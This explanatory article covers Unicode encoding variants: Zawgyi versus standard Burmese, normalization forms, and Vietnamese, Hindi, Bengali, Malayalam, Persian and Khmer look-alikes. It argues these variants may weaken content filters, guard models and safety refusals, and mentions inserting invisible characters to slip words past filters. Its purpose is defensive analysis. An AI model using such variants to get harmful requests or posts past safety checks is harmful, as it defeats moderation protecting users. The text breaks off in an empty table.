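# Competing Text Encodings and Unicode Normalization Variants as Safety Gaps in Content Moderation and Language Models

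## How computers store writing and how language models read it

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers, and in some scripts more than one sequence can represent the same writing. For example, the Burmese word မြန်မာ ("Myanmar") can look the same on two phones that store it differently. One phone uses Unicode, the international standard that assigns each character a number. The other uses Zawgyi, a locally developed scheme that reuses the numbers Unicode assigns to Burmese characters but gives them other meanings.

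| Phone | Numbers stored for မြန်မာ |
|---|---|
| Standard Unicode | U+1019 U+103C U+1014 U+103A U+1019 U+102C |
| Zawgyi | U+103B U+1019 U+1014 U+1039 U+1019 U+102C |

Both sequences come from the addresses of two Google searches for the country's name, shown side by side in *Fixing Burmese* (Carr, Hoffman and Swartz, 2018), a talk on how Google handled Zawgyi. The letters have the same numbers in both rows, but two of the three signs attached to them have different numbers. In the Zawgyi row, one sign also comes before its letter instead of after it.

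A person looking at either phone sees one word, but a program that compares the numbers finds two different strings. This mismatch is a nuisance when it makes a search box miss half the results. It becomes a safety problem when a social network screens posts for threats, or a chatbot has learned to refuse help with a crime, and the protection works on one sequence but fails on the other. Sequences that stand for the same written text are called encoding variants. The problem is unusually severe in Burmese because its internet users were until recently split between Unicode and Zawgyi, according to *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), a paper that builds a Burmese dataset for language research. Vietnamese, Hindi and other languages have milder variants.

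### Code points, glyphs and fonts

Unicode assigns each character a number called its code point. By convention, people write it in hexadecimal (base 16) after the prefix "U+", so the Burmese letter *ma* is U+1019. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter of the standard on its design, gives a range from 0 to 10FFFF, a total of 1,114,112 code points.

A code point identifies a character but doesn't specify its appearance. The shape on the screen is a glyph, and a font is a collection of glyphs. Switching fonts changes how the letter "a" looks but not the number stored for it. A font can also assign unexpected shapes to code points, so that the screen shows something other than what Unicode prescribes for the stored text. According to the Unicode Consortium's FAQ page *Myanmar*, some phone makers installed a Zawgyi font in place of a Unicode one. Those phones display Zawgyi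 text correctly but not standard Unicode Burmese.

"Encoding" can refer to two steps. A character encoding assigns a number to each character. UTF-8, the usual format on the web, then determines how a computer writes those numbers as bytes, units that each hold a value from 0 to 255. A plain English letter takes one byte in UTF-8, and a Burmese character takes three, so U+1019 becomes E1 80 99. Either version of မြန်မာ therefore takes 18 bytes, while "Myanmar" in Latin letters takes seven. The Unicode Consortium holds that the label "UTF-8" does not properly apply to Zawgyi text, but both versions are well-formed as UTF-8. No byte in either one records which scheme the writer's phone used, so a program cannot tell from the format that the text is Zawgyi.

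Facebook's engineers had to deal with this gap between storage and display when they built a converter for Burmese posts. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion*, a post from September 2019, distinguishes the content encoding, in which the author typed a post, from the device encoding, which the reader's phone uses to display it. If the two differ, the reader sees garbled text. Moderation software works only from the content encoding, because it has no display or font.

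### One Hindi syllable and one Burmese syllable

Hindi and Burmese use abugidas, scripts in which every consonant letter carries a built-in vowel and attached signs indicate other vowels. The Hindi letter ह is pronounced *ha*. Adding the sign for *i* makes it हि, *hi*, the first syllable of "Hindi". A computer stores that syllable as two code points, U+0939 for the letter and U+093F for the vowel sign. The sign appears to the left of the letter on screen but comes second in storage, because Unicode generally follows the order in which people type and pronounce the characters.

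The vowel sign is a combining mark, a character that attaches to the letter before it. Accents on Latin letters can be combining marks too. Burmese uses them heavily, and the first syllable of the country's name, မြန်, needs four code points:

- U+1019, the letter *ma*;
- U+103C, a sign for a medial *r*, which the font draws as a line around the letter;
- U+1014, the letter *na*;
- U+103A, a sign named *asat*, which removes the built-in vowel of *na* and so closes the syllable.

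The Hindi counterpart to *asat* is the halant, which means "killer" according to the Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms*, because the sign removes the consonant's vowel. A reader sees မြန် as one unit, but the computer stores it as four numbers. The syllable displays correctly only if the numbers are right, they are in the right order, and the font can handle them.

Most of the room for variation lies in these marks. The Unicode Consortium wants any two people who know the standard to encode the same text as the same sequence of code points, but it concedes that this often does not happen in practice. The standard itself allows some variation. A program may store "é" as the single code point U+00E9 or as a plain "e" followed by a combining accent. Unicode declares the two sequences canonically equivalent, meaning that they are formally the same text, and normalization rewrites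 text so that equivalent sequences become identical. Unicode declares no such equivalence for Zawgyi, so normalization does not turn it into standard Unicode Burmese. A program has to detect Zawgyi first and then convert the text.

### From bytes to tokens

A language model is a program that predicts text piece by piece. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the input text into tokens, which are units from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model receives each token's position in that list, not its letters or glyphs, and looks up a row of learned numbers for that token. *Type-Driven Tokenization for Brahmic Scripts* (Kapila and Bagavathy, 2026) describes a token as atomic to the model, which handles it as one unit even though it may contain several code points. If a user uploads a screenshot instead of typing, the model receives pixels and does not use the stored sequence.

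Byte-pair encoding, one of the two dominant methods for building a language model's vocabulary, starts with a small set of basic units, often the 256 possible bytes, and a large sample of text. The algorithm counts how often each pair of neighbouring units occurs, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, adds it to the vocabulary and repeats. It stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose. In English text, "t" and "h" might join early on, and "the" might form soon afterwards.

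Frequency therefore determines which text gets long tokens. Altıntaş and Raffel explain in *MoTo* (2026) that languages with plenty of text in the sample get entries for whole words, while the rest stay closer to single bytes and need more tokens for the same content. The Burmese word for Myanmar could be one token or eighteen. The counting procedure does not account for two sequences being the same word, so the same disparity can arise between two variants of one language. A sequence that was common in the sample may be a single familiar token to the model, while a rarer variant of it may be split into several.

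The definition of a tokenizer in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) allows for a stage that rewrites the raw text by fixed rules before the tokenizer splits it into tokens. Normalization can be one of those rules, and developers choose whether their model's tokenizer applies it.

### Safety training and filters

To build a chatbot, developers first train a base model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions. Part of this later training, called safety training, teaches it to refuse harmful requests and answer acceptable ones. Typically, people, or other models working from written guidelines, supply sample answers or judge which of two answers is better, and the training makes the preferred kind of answer more probable.

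Safety training teaches a model a tendency rather than giving it a list of banned topics, and the model receives the training examples as tokens. The model can carry the tendency over to wordings and languages that the examples lacked, but only testing can show how far. Altıntaş and Raffel note that later versions of a model inherit the base model's tokenizer. Safety training can therefore change how a model responds to an unusual sequence of tokens, but not how the tokenizer splits the text.

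A filter is a separate program that screens posts, prompts or answers for harmful content. The simplest filter compares the stored characters with a list of forbidden words, so a word in one variant never matches the same word in another unless the text is rewritten first. Modern filters are mostly trained classifiers. Many recent ones are adapted language models, called guard models, which *ProGuard* (2025) describes as assessing both user inputs and the large model's outputs.

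*SEALGuard* (2025) turns a general language model into a safety classifier for Southeast Asian languages. The developers wrap each user message in a fixed template that states the task of checking for unsafe content, lists the unsafe categories, gives the message between two markers, and ends with an instruction to begin the output with "safe" or "unsafe". They then train a small set of additional weights on top of the existing model so that it does this reliably. Other filters have finer labels, such as the one in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which adds "controversial" for content whose status depends on context or the platform's policy.

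The filter and the chat model are separate programs. They may have different tokenizers and training data, and one may normalize its input while the other does not, so they may process the same variant of a text differently. If the filter fails to recognize a harmful request that the chat model understands, safety depends on the model's own refusal. If the chat model can't understand the request either, the user gets a useless answer and little harm follows.

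Social networks are more exposed in this respect because their readers are people, who can understand a post however the text is stored, as long as their phones display it correctly. A threat therefore gets through if the filter fails.

### The argument in five links

The claim that encoding variants leave a gap in safety is a chain of five links:

1. The same written text can exist as different sequences of code points.
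2. The variants reach the language model or the filter as different input.
3. One variant is rare in the text on which the developers trained the system.
4. Refusals or filters therefore work worse on that variant.
5. Ordinary people write in it.

Each link can hold or fail on its own, and each calls for its own kind of evidence. That one text has several stored forms is a matter of record for any given script, since anyone can look up the code points. It is true of Burmese and of accented Latin letters, and barely true of plain English, where the letter "b" has one ordinary code point. (Somebody can still swap in a look-alike from another alphabet, but that is a disguise and not a usual way of writing the word.)

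A system may also remove the difference between variants before a model reads the text. If a platform converts all Zawgyi posts to Unicode before screening them, or a tokenizer normalizes its input, the variants become the same sequence and later steps cannot distinguish them. When the software is public, this is easy to check by running both variants through it and comparing the output. Commercial services are harder to check because outsiders rarely know what happens to a message before the model receives it.

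How rare a variant is for a model depends on how often it appears in the training text, which few developers publish. The variant's share of the open web is only a proxy, because developers clean their data and may convert the variant, discard it as gibberish or leave it unchanged. A variant can also be well represented in the base model's training text but missing from the much smaller set of examples used in safety training.

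The argument depends most on the inference in the fourth link. Different tokens and scarce data make weaker protection plausible but do not guarantee it. A model may have seen enough of the rare variant to connect it with the common one, or it may understand so little of it that it cannot help with a harmful request even if it does not refuse. A model may also refuse harmless requests, or a filter may flag innocent posts, which would serve users of that variant badly in a different way. The direct test is to give a system the same requests in both variants, keep everything else fixed, and compare the refusals or labels. Few such tests on language models have been published, so much of the case for this link has to rest on related evidence.

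Most people never choose which variant they write in. Their keyboard produces one, their phone displays it correctly, and nothing on the screen shows that another exists. If the protections are weaker on that variant, these people receive threats that the filter missed and have harmless posts removed by mistake. The weakness would be purely a security problem if only attackers used the variant, on purpose, to get text past a filter.

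## Composed and decomposed characters in Vietnamese and Indic scripts

Unicode defines which sequences of code points count as the same text, and normalization removes only the differences those definitions cover. They cover the variants of Vietnamese vowels, dotted Hindi letters, two-part Bengali vowel signs and one pair of Burmese signs, so normalization merges these. The merged form is not always the single code point a programmer might expect, and a filter that relies on the wrong form can miss words on its own list.

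### Two kinds of equivalence

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025), an annex to the Unicode Standard, defines two sequences of code points as canonically equivalent if they represent the same abstract character and always look and behave the same when displayed correctly. This covers letters like "é", which can be stored whole or in parts, and a "q" with a dot above and a dot below, whose dots can be stored in either order. It also covers the ohm sign, U+2126, and the Greek capital omega, although each is a single code point.

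Compatibility equivalence is weaker. It links sequences that stand for the same character or characters but may look or behave differently, such as the Roman numeral Ⅳ (U+2163) and the letters "IV", or a superscript 5 and an ordinary one. Treating these as identical can destroy meaning, as when "i⁹" becomes "i9". The Consortium therefore warns against applying compatibility normalization blindly to arbitrary text. It compares this to converting upper case to lower case, which helps with some comparisons but alters the text.

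The Vietnamese and Indic variants are canonically equivalent, so a system can merge them without taking that risk.

### The algorithm and its four forms

The algorithm has up to three steps:

1. It splits every character that has a listed decomposition, then splits the results again until nothing more will split.
2. It sorts combining marks that stand next to each other. Each character has a number called its canonical combining class. Letters and most other characters have class zero and stay where they are. Marks with other numbers move into ascending order, and marks with the same number keep the order they arrived in.
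3. It works through the text from the start and joins pairs that have a single-code-point equivalent, unless that equivalent is on an exclusion list.

Step 2 reorders marks only where their order doesn't affect how the letter looks. A circumflex and an acute accent both sit above the letter, and swapping them changes its appearance, so they share a class and the algorithm keeps their order. A dot below the letter doesn't affect the placement of either accent, so it has a different, lower class, and the algorithm always puts it first.

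The four standard forms differ in two ways. NFD and NFC use only canonical decompositions, while NFKD and NFKC also use compatibility decompositions. NFD and NFKD stop after step 2, while NFC and NFKC continue to step 3.

| Form | Decompositions applied | Recomposes? | ệ (U+1EC7) becomes | Ⅳ (U+2163) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | canonical | no | U+0065 U+0323 U+0302 | U+2163 |
| NFC | canonical | yes | U+1EC7 | U+2163 |
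| NFKD | canonical and compatibility | no | U+0065 U+0323 U+0302 | "IV" |
| NFKC | canonical and compatibility | yes | U+1EC7 | "IV" |

NFKC does not turn "IV" back into the one-piece numeral, because step 3 joins only canonical pairs.

Each normalization form gives the same output for canonically equivalent strings, so a program can compare the results number by number. Normalizing the output again in the same form changes nothing. All four forms leave text unchanged if it contains only ASCII, the 128 basic characters that cover ordinary English, so a developer who tests a filter only in plain English can't tell whether it normalizes its input.

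### One Vietnamese letter in three storages

Vietnamese vowels can carry two marks. In ệ, the second vowel of "Việt", the circumflex makes the vowel *ê* instead of *e*, and the dot below marks the tone. A computer may store the letter as one code point, as three (e, the circumflex and the dot), or as two (ê and the dot). The table shows how the algorithm processes each form.

| Storage | Code points | After splitting | After sorting (NFD) | After joining (NFC) |
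|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composed | U+1EC7 | U+0065 U+0323 U+0302 | U+0065 U+0323 U+0302 | U+1EC7 |
| Decomposed | U+0065 U+0323 U+0302 | U+0065 U+0323 U+0302 | U+0065 U+0323 U+0302 | U+1EC7 |
| Mixed | U+00EA U+0323 | U+0065 U+0302 U+0323 | U+0065 U+0323 U+0302 | U+1EC7 |

The composed letter splits in two stages. The Unicode Consortium's *Latin Extended Additional* (2025), the code chart that contains most Vietnamese letters, defines U+1EC7 as ẹ (U+1EB9) plus a circumflex, and ẹ as "e" plus a dot below. Only the mixed form needs sorting, because its ê splits into "e" and a circumflex, which puts the circumflex before the dot. Step 2 swaps the two marks. Step 3 then joins "e" with the dot to make ẹ, and ẹ with the circumflex to make ệ, without rebuilding the ê that the writer's computer stored.

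Two other sequences are canonically equivalent to these: ẹ followed by a circumflex, and a plain "e" with the circumflex stored before the dot. The letter can therefore be stored in five ways. "Việt" is four code points in composed form, five in mixed form and six when fully decomposed, and a program that skips normalization treats these as different strings.

### Where the mixed and decomposed forms come from

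The mixed form goes back to the limits of older computer systems. Vietnamese has twelve vowel letters and six tones, one of them unmarked, which gives 72 combinations. Six of these are plain Latin letters. The other 66 and đ make 67 letters outside ASCII, or 134 with capitals. A one-byte code page, the usual way to store text before Unicode, has 256 positions, and ASCII takes up half of them, leaving too few for all 134 letters. Microsoft's Vietnamese code page, 1258, therefore gives vowels such as ê their own positions and stores the tone marks separately.

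Few programs still use that code page directly, but Microsoft's Vietnamese keyboard layout follows it. *What's the difference between Tiếng Việt, Tiếng Việt, and Tiếng Việt?* (2012), a blog post that describes the same three ways of storing ế, identifies this layout as the real source of the mixed form. Typing ế on it produces one code point for ê and another for the tone. The post is not enough to show how common the mixed form is now, because it is more than a decade old and Vietnamese speakers have other typing software.

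Fully decomposed Vietnamese is harder to trace to a particular keyboard. The same post describes it as a form that Microsoft seldom uses, but software can produce it while processing text. The opinion paper *Døñ't Tòuch Mý Dïąçrıtīcs* (Gorman and Pinter, 2024) describes a common routine for removing accents, which converts text to NFD, so that the marks become separate characters, and then deletes them. If a program converts the text but doesn't delete the marks or recompose the letters, the text stays fully decomposed.

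Joining strings can also create a variant. The Unicode Consortium warns that joining two normalized strings does not always produce a normalized string. For example, ê and a lone combining dot below are each valid NFC, but together they are the mixed form of ệ. A system that normalizes a message in pieces and then joins them can therefore produce a sequence that the writer never typed, unless it normalizes again around each join.

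The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, recommends NFC for all content, and according to the annex, much text is already in that form. Mixed and decomposed forms may therefore be the rare variant in the argument's third link, although neither point shows how rare they are in Vietnamese.

### The Hindi word for flood

Hindi writes some sounds by adding a dot, the nukta, to an existing letter. The word for flood, बाढ़ (*bāṛh*), ends in a dotted letter that a computer can store whole as U+095D or as the undotted ढ (U+0922) followed by the nukta (U+093C):

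- whole: U+092C U+093E U+095D;
- in parts: U+092C U+093E U+0922 U+093C.

Gorman and Pinter found both spellings in the Hindi Dependency Treebank, a collection of sentences annotated for grammar. The treebank was used in a 2017 competition for parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. Professionals prepared it for other researchers, so less carefully edited Hindi probably mixes the two spellings as well.

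Normalization converts both spellings to the decomposed form. Step 1 splits U+095D into U+0922 and U+093C. Step 3 would normally rejoin them, as it does with the Vietnamese letter, but U+095D is a composition exclusion, a character that the algorithm splits and never rebuilds. The Unicode Consortium's *Devanagari* (2025), the code chart for the script used to write Hindi, lists eight such dotted letters, U+0958 to U+095F, and states that their NFC form is the decomposed sequence.

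NFKC separates the nukta from its letter. Gorman and Pinter mistakenly write that it "composes the *nuqta* with its glyph" (*nuqta* is another spelling of nukta). NFKC differs from NFC only in its decomposition step and uses the same exclusion list in step 3, and the Unicode Consortium states that no excluded character can occur in any of the four normalization forms. After NFKC, both spellings of बाढ़ end in U+0922 U+093C.

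The mistake does not undermine their experiment, which only required the two spellings to become identical. They first reproduced an existing parser's results on the Hindi data as published. It scored 87.09 on a measure of how many words are attached to the right word in the sentence with the right grammatical label. They then applied NFKC to both the training and the test text, kept every other setting the same, and got 87.38. The gain of 0.29 points removes 2.25 percent of the remaining errors. Gorman and Pinter call it modest but note that it takes almost no effort. The experiment measures how much mixing two spellings in one dataset lowers accuracy. It does not show what happens when a system trained on one spelling is given only the other, which matters most for safety. The maintainers of the treebank have since marked the inconsistency as fixed.

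The wrong belief about NFKC could have worse effects in a moderation filter. Suppose a moderator adds a forbidden Hindi word to a list, and the keyboard produces U+095D. If the software normalizes incoming posts to NFC or NFKC but leaves the list as typed, that entry can never match, because normalized text does not contain U+095D. The filter would miss the word in both spellings, even in posts that originally matched the list entry exactly. Normalizing the list as well solves the problem.

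### Why the exclusions exist

The designers of NFC, the "composed" normalization form, deliberately made it break some letters apart. Martin (2025), answering a question about one of these Hindi letters on the Unicode mailing list, explained that NFC was mainly meant to match existing text, not to save memory by using single code points. An early proposal for the form aimed to leave most identifiers then in use unchanged. Experts on Devanagari favoured the decomposed spelling, so the designers created the exclusions to preserve it. Charlotte Buff, in the answer Martin was expanding on, presumed that this preference came from ISCII, an older Indian encoding standard that also stored the nukta separately.

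The script-specific part of the exclusion list covers letters with certain marks in Indian scripts, Tibetan and Hebrew. The Unicode Consortium describes it as a one-time adjustment that has not changed since 2001. Other characters are excluded for technical reasons, such as the ohm sign, which always becomes an omega. Another group of exclusions protects old text. If Unicode adds a single code point for a letter that people could already write in parts, the algorithm must not start joining those parts, or text that was already in NFC would no longer be in NFC.

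The exclusions apply to particular letters, not to the nukta itself. Three other Devanagari letters, U+0929, U+0931 and U+0934, also consist of a base letter and a nukta, but they are not on the list, so NFC joins their parts into one code point. They mainly transcribe sounds of Dravidian languages such as Tamil, so they rarely appear in ordinary Hindi. A programmer who tested NFC on one of them would wrongly conclude that it also composes the eight excluded letters that Hindi uses.

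### A Bengali word that NFC puts half together

Bengali's vowel sign for *o* has two pieces, one on each side of its consonant. In কো (*ko*), the sign can be encoded as a single code point, U+09CB, or as its two pieces, U+09C7 and U+09BE. The sign for *au* works the same way, with U+09CC equivalent to U+09C7 and U+09D7. The Unicode Consortium's code chart *Bengali* (2025) gives both equivalences and advises software to handle each sign as a unit. NFC joins the pieces into a single code point because neither sign is on the exclusion list.

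Bengali also has dotted letters, though, and three of them are exclusions, as in Hindi. The word দৌড় (*dauṛ*, "run" or "race") contains both an *au* sign and one of these letters:

| Storage | Code points |
|---|---|
| Both whole | U+09A6 U+09CC U+09DC |
| Both in parts (NFD) | U+09A6 U+09C7 U+09D7 U+09A1 U+09BC |
| After NFC | U+09A6 U+09CC U+09A1 U+09BC |

NFC joins the vowel sign into one character but splits the letter into parts. Its output matches neither of the other two rows, so it would change both text from a keyboard that always uses whole characters and text from a program that always uses parts. Gorman and Pinter advise developers that any of the four normalization forms will do if applied consistently.

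### The order of two Burmese signs

Separately from Zawgyi, standard Unicode Burmese can vary in the order in which its marks are stored. The word နှင့် ("and" or "with") ends in the letter *nga* with two signs attached, *asat* (U+103A) and a dot below (U+1037) that marks a tone. The signs don't touch, so a reader cannot tell which one the computer stored first.

People usually type *asat* before the dot. Hosken, in *Representing Myanmar in Unicode* (2012), explains that normalization puts them the other way round:

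- as typed: U+1014 U+103E U+1004 U+103A U+1037;
- after normalization: U+1014 U+103E U+1004 U+1037 U+103A.

All four forms give the second sequence, since no single code point combines the two signs and only the sorting step has any effect. (One later sentence in the document states the required order backwards, but Hosken's code for checking Burmese text puts the dot first.) Hosken attributes the order to an oversight in checking the standard, which gave the dot a lower combining class than *asat*. The Unicode Consortium cannot correct this now because its stability rules forbid changing a character's combining class. The Consortium publishes Hosken's note for information and does not endorse it, but the annex on normalization also requires that normalizing a string give the same result in every later version.

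Normalization mostly puts Vietnamese text in the form that well-behaved software already produces, but it puts Burmese text in a different order from the one people type. A server that normalizes text can therefore change the order of the characters in a message. If developers trained a filter on normalized text and then ran it on posts as people typed them, every word with this pair of signs would reach the filter in an order absent from its training data. Hosken recommends that software for displaying, searching and sorting Burmese accept both orders.

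Display software has had to deal with the same problem, even though readers never see the difference. In 2013, Esfahbod (2013), in *[Myanmar] Prevent reordering between Asat and Dot below*, changed HarfBuzz, a library that selects and positions glyphs from a font, to stop it from swapping the two signs. He called the change a hack for the time being. It reduced failures on a Burmese test set of more than 1.1 million items from 23 to 15.

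Keyboards add to the variation. Hosken wrote in 2012 that Burmese layouts had little standardization and that most were of low quality, because Burmese syllables can carry several marks and it is unreasonable to expect people to type them in the prescribed order. A good keyboard reorders the marks as the user types, but backspace may then delete a different mark from the one typed last.

Burmese also has the more familiar kind of variation, between composed and decomposed forms. The independent vowel ဦ can be encoded as U+1026 or as U+1025 followed by U+102E. People often ask which is correct, and Hosken answers "either", because the two are canonically equivalent. NFC turns both into U+1026.

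Arabic marks can also be stored in different orders. Gorman and Pinter show the same Arabic word with its marks in canonical order in one research corpus and in a different order in another. Normalization removes that difference, as it does for *asat* and the dot below in Burmese. But most other Burmese signs have combining class zero, so normalization never reorders them, and some sequences that look the same on screen remain different.

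## Look-alike sequences that normalization does not merge

Some sequences of code points look the same to readers, but Unicode does not declare them equivalent, so none of the four normalization forms merges them. A filter that applies NFC correctly still ends up with two different strings. The table gives one example from each of four groups, with the sequence that the Unicode Standard prescribes in the second column.

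| Text | Prescribed sequence | Look-alike sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi आ (the vowel *ā*) | U+0906 | U+0905 U+093E |
| Malayalam ൻ (a final *n*) | U+0D7B | U+0D28 U+0D4D U+200D |
| Persian ریال ("rial") | U+0631 U+06CC U+0627 U+0644 | U+0631 U+064A U+0627 U+0644 |
| Burmese ကို (*ko*) | U+1000 U+102D U+102F | U+1000 U+102F U+102D |

### A Hindi vowel built from parts

Hindi has separate letters for vowels that begin a word. The letter आ looks like the letter अ (*a*) followed by the vowel sign ा, and someone who types it that way stores two code points instead of one. The word आप ("you") then has three code points instead of two.

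The Unicode Consortium lists U+0905 U+093E in a column headed "Do Not Use", along with sequences that imitate 16 other Devanagari vowel letters. Some letters have two imitations. For example, U+0905 U+094B and U+0906 U+0947 both look like ओ (*o*), U+0913. A similar table covers consonants, many of which look like a shortened letter plus a vertical stroke.

Normalization therefore merges some Devanagari variants but not others. NFC merges the two spellings of बाढ़, the word for flood, because the dotted letter has a decomposition. The Devanagari code chart gives no decomposition for U+0906, so NFC does not merge it with the sequence U+0905 U+093E. The "Do Not Use" column shows which sequence to avoid, but it doesn't make the two equivalent, and a keyboard can still produce the wrong one.

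### Malayalam final consonants

Malayalam, the language of the Indian state of Kerala, has special letters called chillus for certain consonants with no vowel after them. Before Unicode 5.1, released in 2008, a chillu had no code point of its own. Text stored it as the ordinary consonant, the sign that removes its vowel, and the zero width joiner (U+200D), an invisible character that affects how neighbouring letters are drawn. The word ഞാൻ ("I") therefore has two stored forms:

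- since Unicode 5.1: U+0D1E U+0D3E U+0D7B;
- before: U+0D1E U+0D3E U+0D28 U+0D4D U+200D.

Five chillus have an older sequence, the same five that the Unicode Consortium describes as common. The Consortium tells developers that their software must handle both forms because older data still contains the older sequences.

The cluster ൻ്റ (*ṉṯa*) is harder to deal with. It has three encodings, all of them widespread according to the Consortium, because software has been slow to adopt the recommended one:

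- recommended: U+0D7B U+0D4D U+0D31;
- older: U+0D28 U+0D4D U+0D31;
- older, with the joiner: U+0D28 U+0D4D U+200D U+0D31.

The last of these was also the old way to store ൻറ, in which the same letters stand side by side instead of stacked. The Consortium advises developers to read this sequence as the stacked form only if they know that their text does not use it for the side-by-side form. A program can't always tell from the code points alone which form the writer saw.

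People can insert invisible characters into a forbidden word to get it past a filter, so a developer may delete all such characters before screening. Deleting the joiner from older Malayalam text leaves U+0D28 U+0D4D, which normally displays as ന്, with a visible sign over the letter, and still doesn't match U+0D7B. Persian uses a related invisible character, the zero width non-joiner (U+200C), to keep some letters apart. The Unicode Consortium warns that removing it can change the meaning of a text or make it meaningless.

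### Arabic and Persian letters

Arabic letters have up to four shapes, depending on whether they stand alone or at the start, middle or end of a joined group. In *Every character has a story #18*, a post on a Microsoft developer blog, Kaplan (2006) discusses how this affects the letter yeh, which has one code point for Arabic (U+064A) and another for Persian (U+06CC). At the start or in the middle, the Arabic letter has two dots below it, and so does the Persian one, according to the character reference site EveryChar. At the end, the Arabic letter normally keeps its dots and the Persian letter loses them.

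The two versions of ریال look the same because the yeh is not at the end of the word. The name Ali ends in yeh, so a reader can see the difference between Persian علی and Arabic علي. Arabic kaf (U+0643) and the Persian letter, which Unicode names keheh (U+06A9), likewise look alike at the start of کتاب ("book") but usually differ at the end of a word. Someone who types Persian on an Arabic keyboard will produce the Arabic code points, often with no visible difference.

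According to Wiktionary, final Arabic yeh as written in the Nile Valley can look like final Persian yeh, which has no dots. Alef maksura (U+0649), a separate Arabic letter for a final *ā*, also has no dots.

Two domain names that look identical could lead to different websites, so ICANN (2025), which coordinates them, has rules for Arabic script that go beyond normalization. The rules treat kaf and keheh as variants of each other, and do the same for alef maksura and Persian yeh. They don't allow both letters of a pair in the same label, the part of an address between dots. These rules are good evidence that the letters are confusable, but they don't show how often Persian posts contain Arabic code points.

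### Marks in the wrong order

Burmese ကို consists of the letter *ka*, a vowel sign above it and another below. The Unicode Consortium prescribes the upper sign first. Since the two signs don't touch, the reverse order can look the same if the software draws it without marking an error. Normalization puts *asat* and the dot below in a fixed order, but it does not reorder these two vowel signs.

A developer can't solve this by sorting every mark into one fixed order, because the position of *asat* can matter. It may follow a consonant, a medial *y* or one of the *aa* vowel signs. In the word ယောက်ျား ("man" or "husband"), it comes before the medial *y* because the consonant under it is pronounced twice but written once.

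Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, has a similar problem with small consonants attached to a larger one. The word for woman, ស្ត្រី, has a small *t* below its first letter and a small *r* that wraps around to the left. Each consists of an invisible sign (U+17D2) and a consonant, and the pairs can be stored in either order:

- *t* first: U+179F U+17D2 U+178F U+17D2 U+179A U+17B8;
- *r* first: U+179F U+17D2 U+179A U+17D2 U+178F U+17B8.

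IDRI's *Khmer Encoding Structure*, a proposal from a Cambodian institute, attributes the variety to ambiguities in the encoding and to simple keyboards that produce one code point at a time. People want to type the parts of a syllable in different orders, and these keyboards store the parts as typed. IDRI proposes a single encoding for each visual form and, like Hosken for Burmese, wants keyboards to put the parts in order.

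### Why Unicode keeps them apart

Some of these pairs are different characters that look alike. If Unicode declared the two yehs equivalent, normalization would turn one into the other everywhere, including at the ends of words, where readers can see the difference. The Burmese letter *wa* (U+101D) and digit zero (U+1040) look identical in some fonts, but merging them would confuse words with numbers.

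The Arabic hamza is a small mark that can sit above a letter. The Unicode Consortium generally encodes it as a separate combining mark when it represents a sound of its own, such as a glottal stop, but gives the letter and hamza a single code point when together they form a new letter. Unicode 7.0 added one such letter, beh with hamza above (U+08A1), whose encoding has been disputed. It can look the same as an ordinary beh (U+0628) followed by the combining hamza (U+0654), but the two are not equivalent.

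The character U+08A1 caused concern at the IETF, which develops internet protocols, because its rules for domain names rely on normalization. In 2015, the Internet Architecture Board asked the IETF to resolve the issue. The IETF made no exception for the character, and according to its record of the discussion, U+08A1 was not an isolated case.

The two forms of आ represent the same letter, so normalization keeps them apart for a different reason. The Unicode Consortium encodes each vowel letter as a single unit, even if a reader can break its shape into parts. Vowel signs belong on consonants, so अ plus a vowel sign is a mistake and needs no equivalent.

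Unicode can't easily revise these decisions, because its stability rules protect text that is already normalized. If Unicode now declared U+0905 U+093E equivalent to U+0906, NFC would have to change at least one of them in existing text. For Burmese, Hosken's Unicode technical note refers to a one-time change in Unicode 5.1 and rules out any more. The Unicode Consortium can still recommend one sequence over another, as it does for Hindi and Malayalam, but software has to implement those recommendations separately from normalization.

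### Why only some screens show an error

Shaping engines (libraries such as HarfBuzz) often check each cluster, roughly a syllable, before drawing it. If the engine finds a mark where it doesn't expect one, it inserts a dotted circle (◌) to flag the problem. Lindenberg (2020), in *Issues in Devanagari cluster validation*, tested how browsers and fonts apply these checks, including to the sequences in the "Do Not Use" tables. The table below shows some of his results. The three browser columns use the same font, Noto Sans Devanagari, and the last two columns show fonts that Apple includes with its computers.

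| Sequence | Imitates | Edge (old version) | Firefox | Safari | Devanagari Sangam MN | Devanagari MT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U+0905 U+093E | आ | circle | circle | circle | circle | no circle |
| U+090F U+0947 | ऐ | circle | circle | circle | circle | no circle |
| U+0909 U+0941 | ऊ | no circle | circle | circle | circle | no circle |
| U+0905 U+0945 | ॲ | no circle | circle | circle | no circle | no circle |
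| U+0930 U+094D U+0907 | ई | no circle | circle | no circle | no circle | no circle |

Firefox's engine, HarfBuzz, rejected all the forbidden sequences. Lindenberg found little recognizable logic in which sequences the other engines accepted. Devanagari MT performs no checks and doesn't contain a dotted circle. The results are from August 2020, and the newer version of Edge also uses HarfBuzz. "No circle" means only that the software accepted the sequence, so the result may still differ slightly from the real letter.

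Part of the disagreement comes from the documentation. The Unicode Standard has no concise definition of a valid Devanagari cluster, and Lindenberg had to assemble one from statements scattered across a chapter. Microsoft's documentation for its Devanagari engine gives different patterns. For the vowel ऋ (*r̥*) with a small *r* sign above it, the standard prescribes U+0930 U+0943, while Microsoft's patterns also allow U+0930 U+094D U+090B. Lindenberg shows that, with the Noto font, Firefox and the old Edge drew the *r* sign above the vowel for both sequences.

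Strict checking can also reject legitimate text. People have used Devanagari for nearly 2,000 years and for more than 200 languages, so it is easier to list the combinations that software must support than those it should forbid. HarfBuzz was less strict about the order of marks. With the Noto font, it accepted two vowel signs on one consonant in either order, although Lindenberg found that one order was clearly preferred.

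Both Lindenberg and IDRI want software to make invalid sequences visible, because a writer has no reason to correct the text unless something like a dotted circle marks the error. But a Hindi reader can probably still recognize a threat with a dotted circle in the middle of a word, even if a filter doesn't match it. Lindenberg tested how the sequences display, so his results don't show how many Hindi posts contain them.

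### Where spelling variation begins

Many languages have words with more than one accepted spelling. These spellings also use different code points, but readers can see the difference, so they are spelling variants, not encoding variants.

| Word | One spelling | Another spelling |
|---|---|---|
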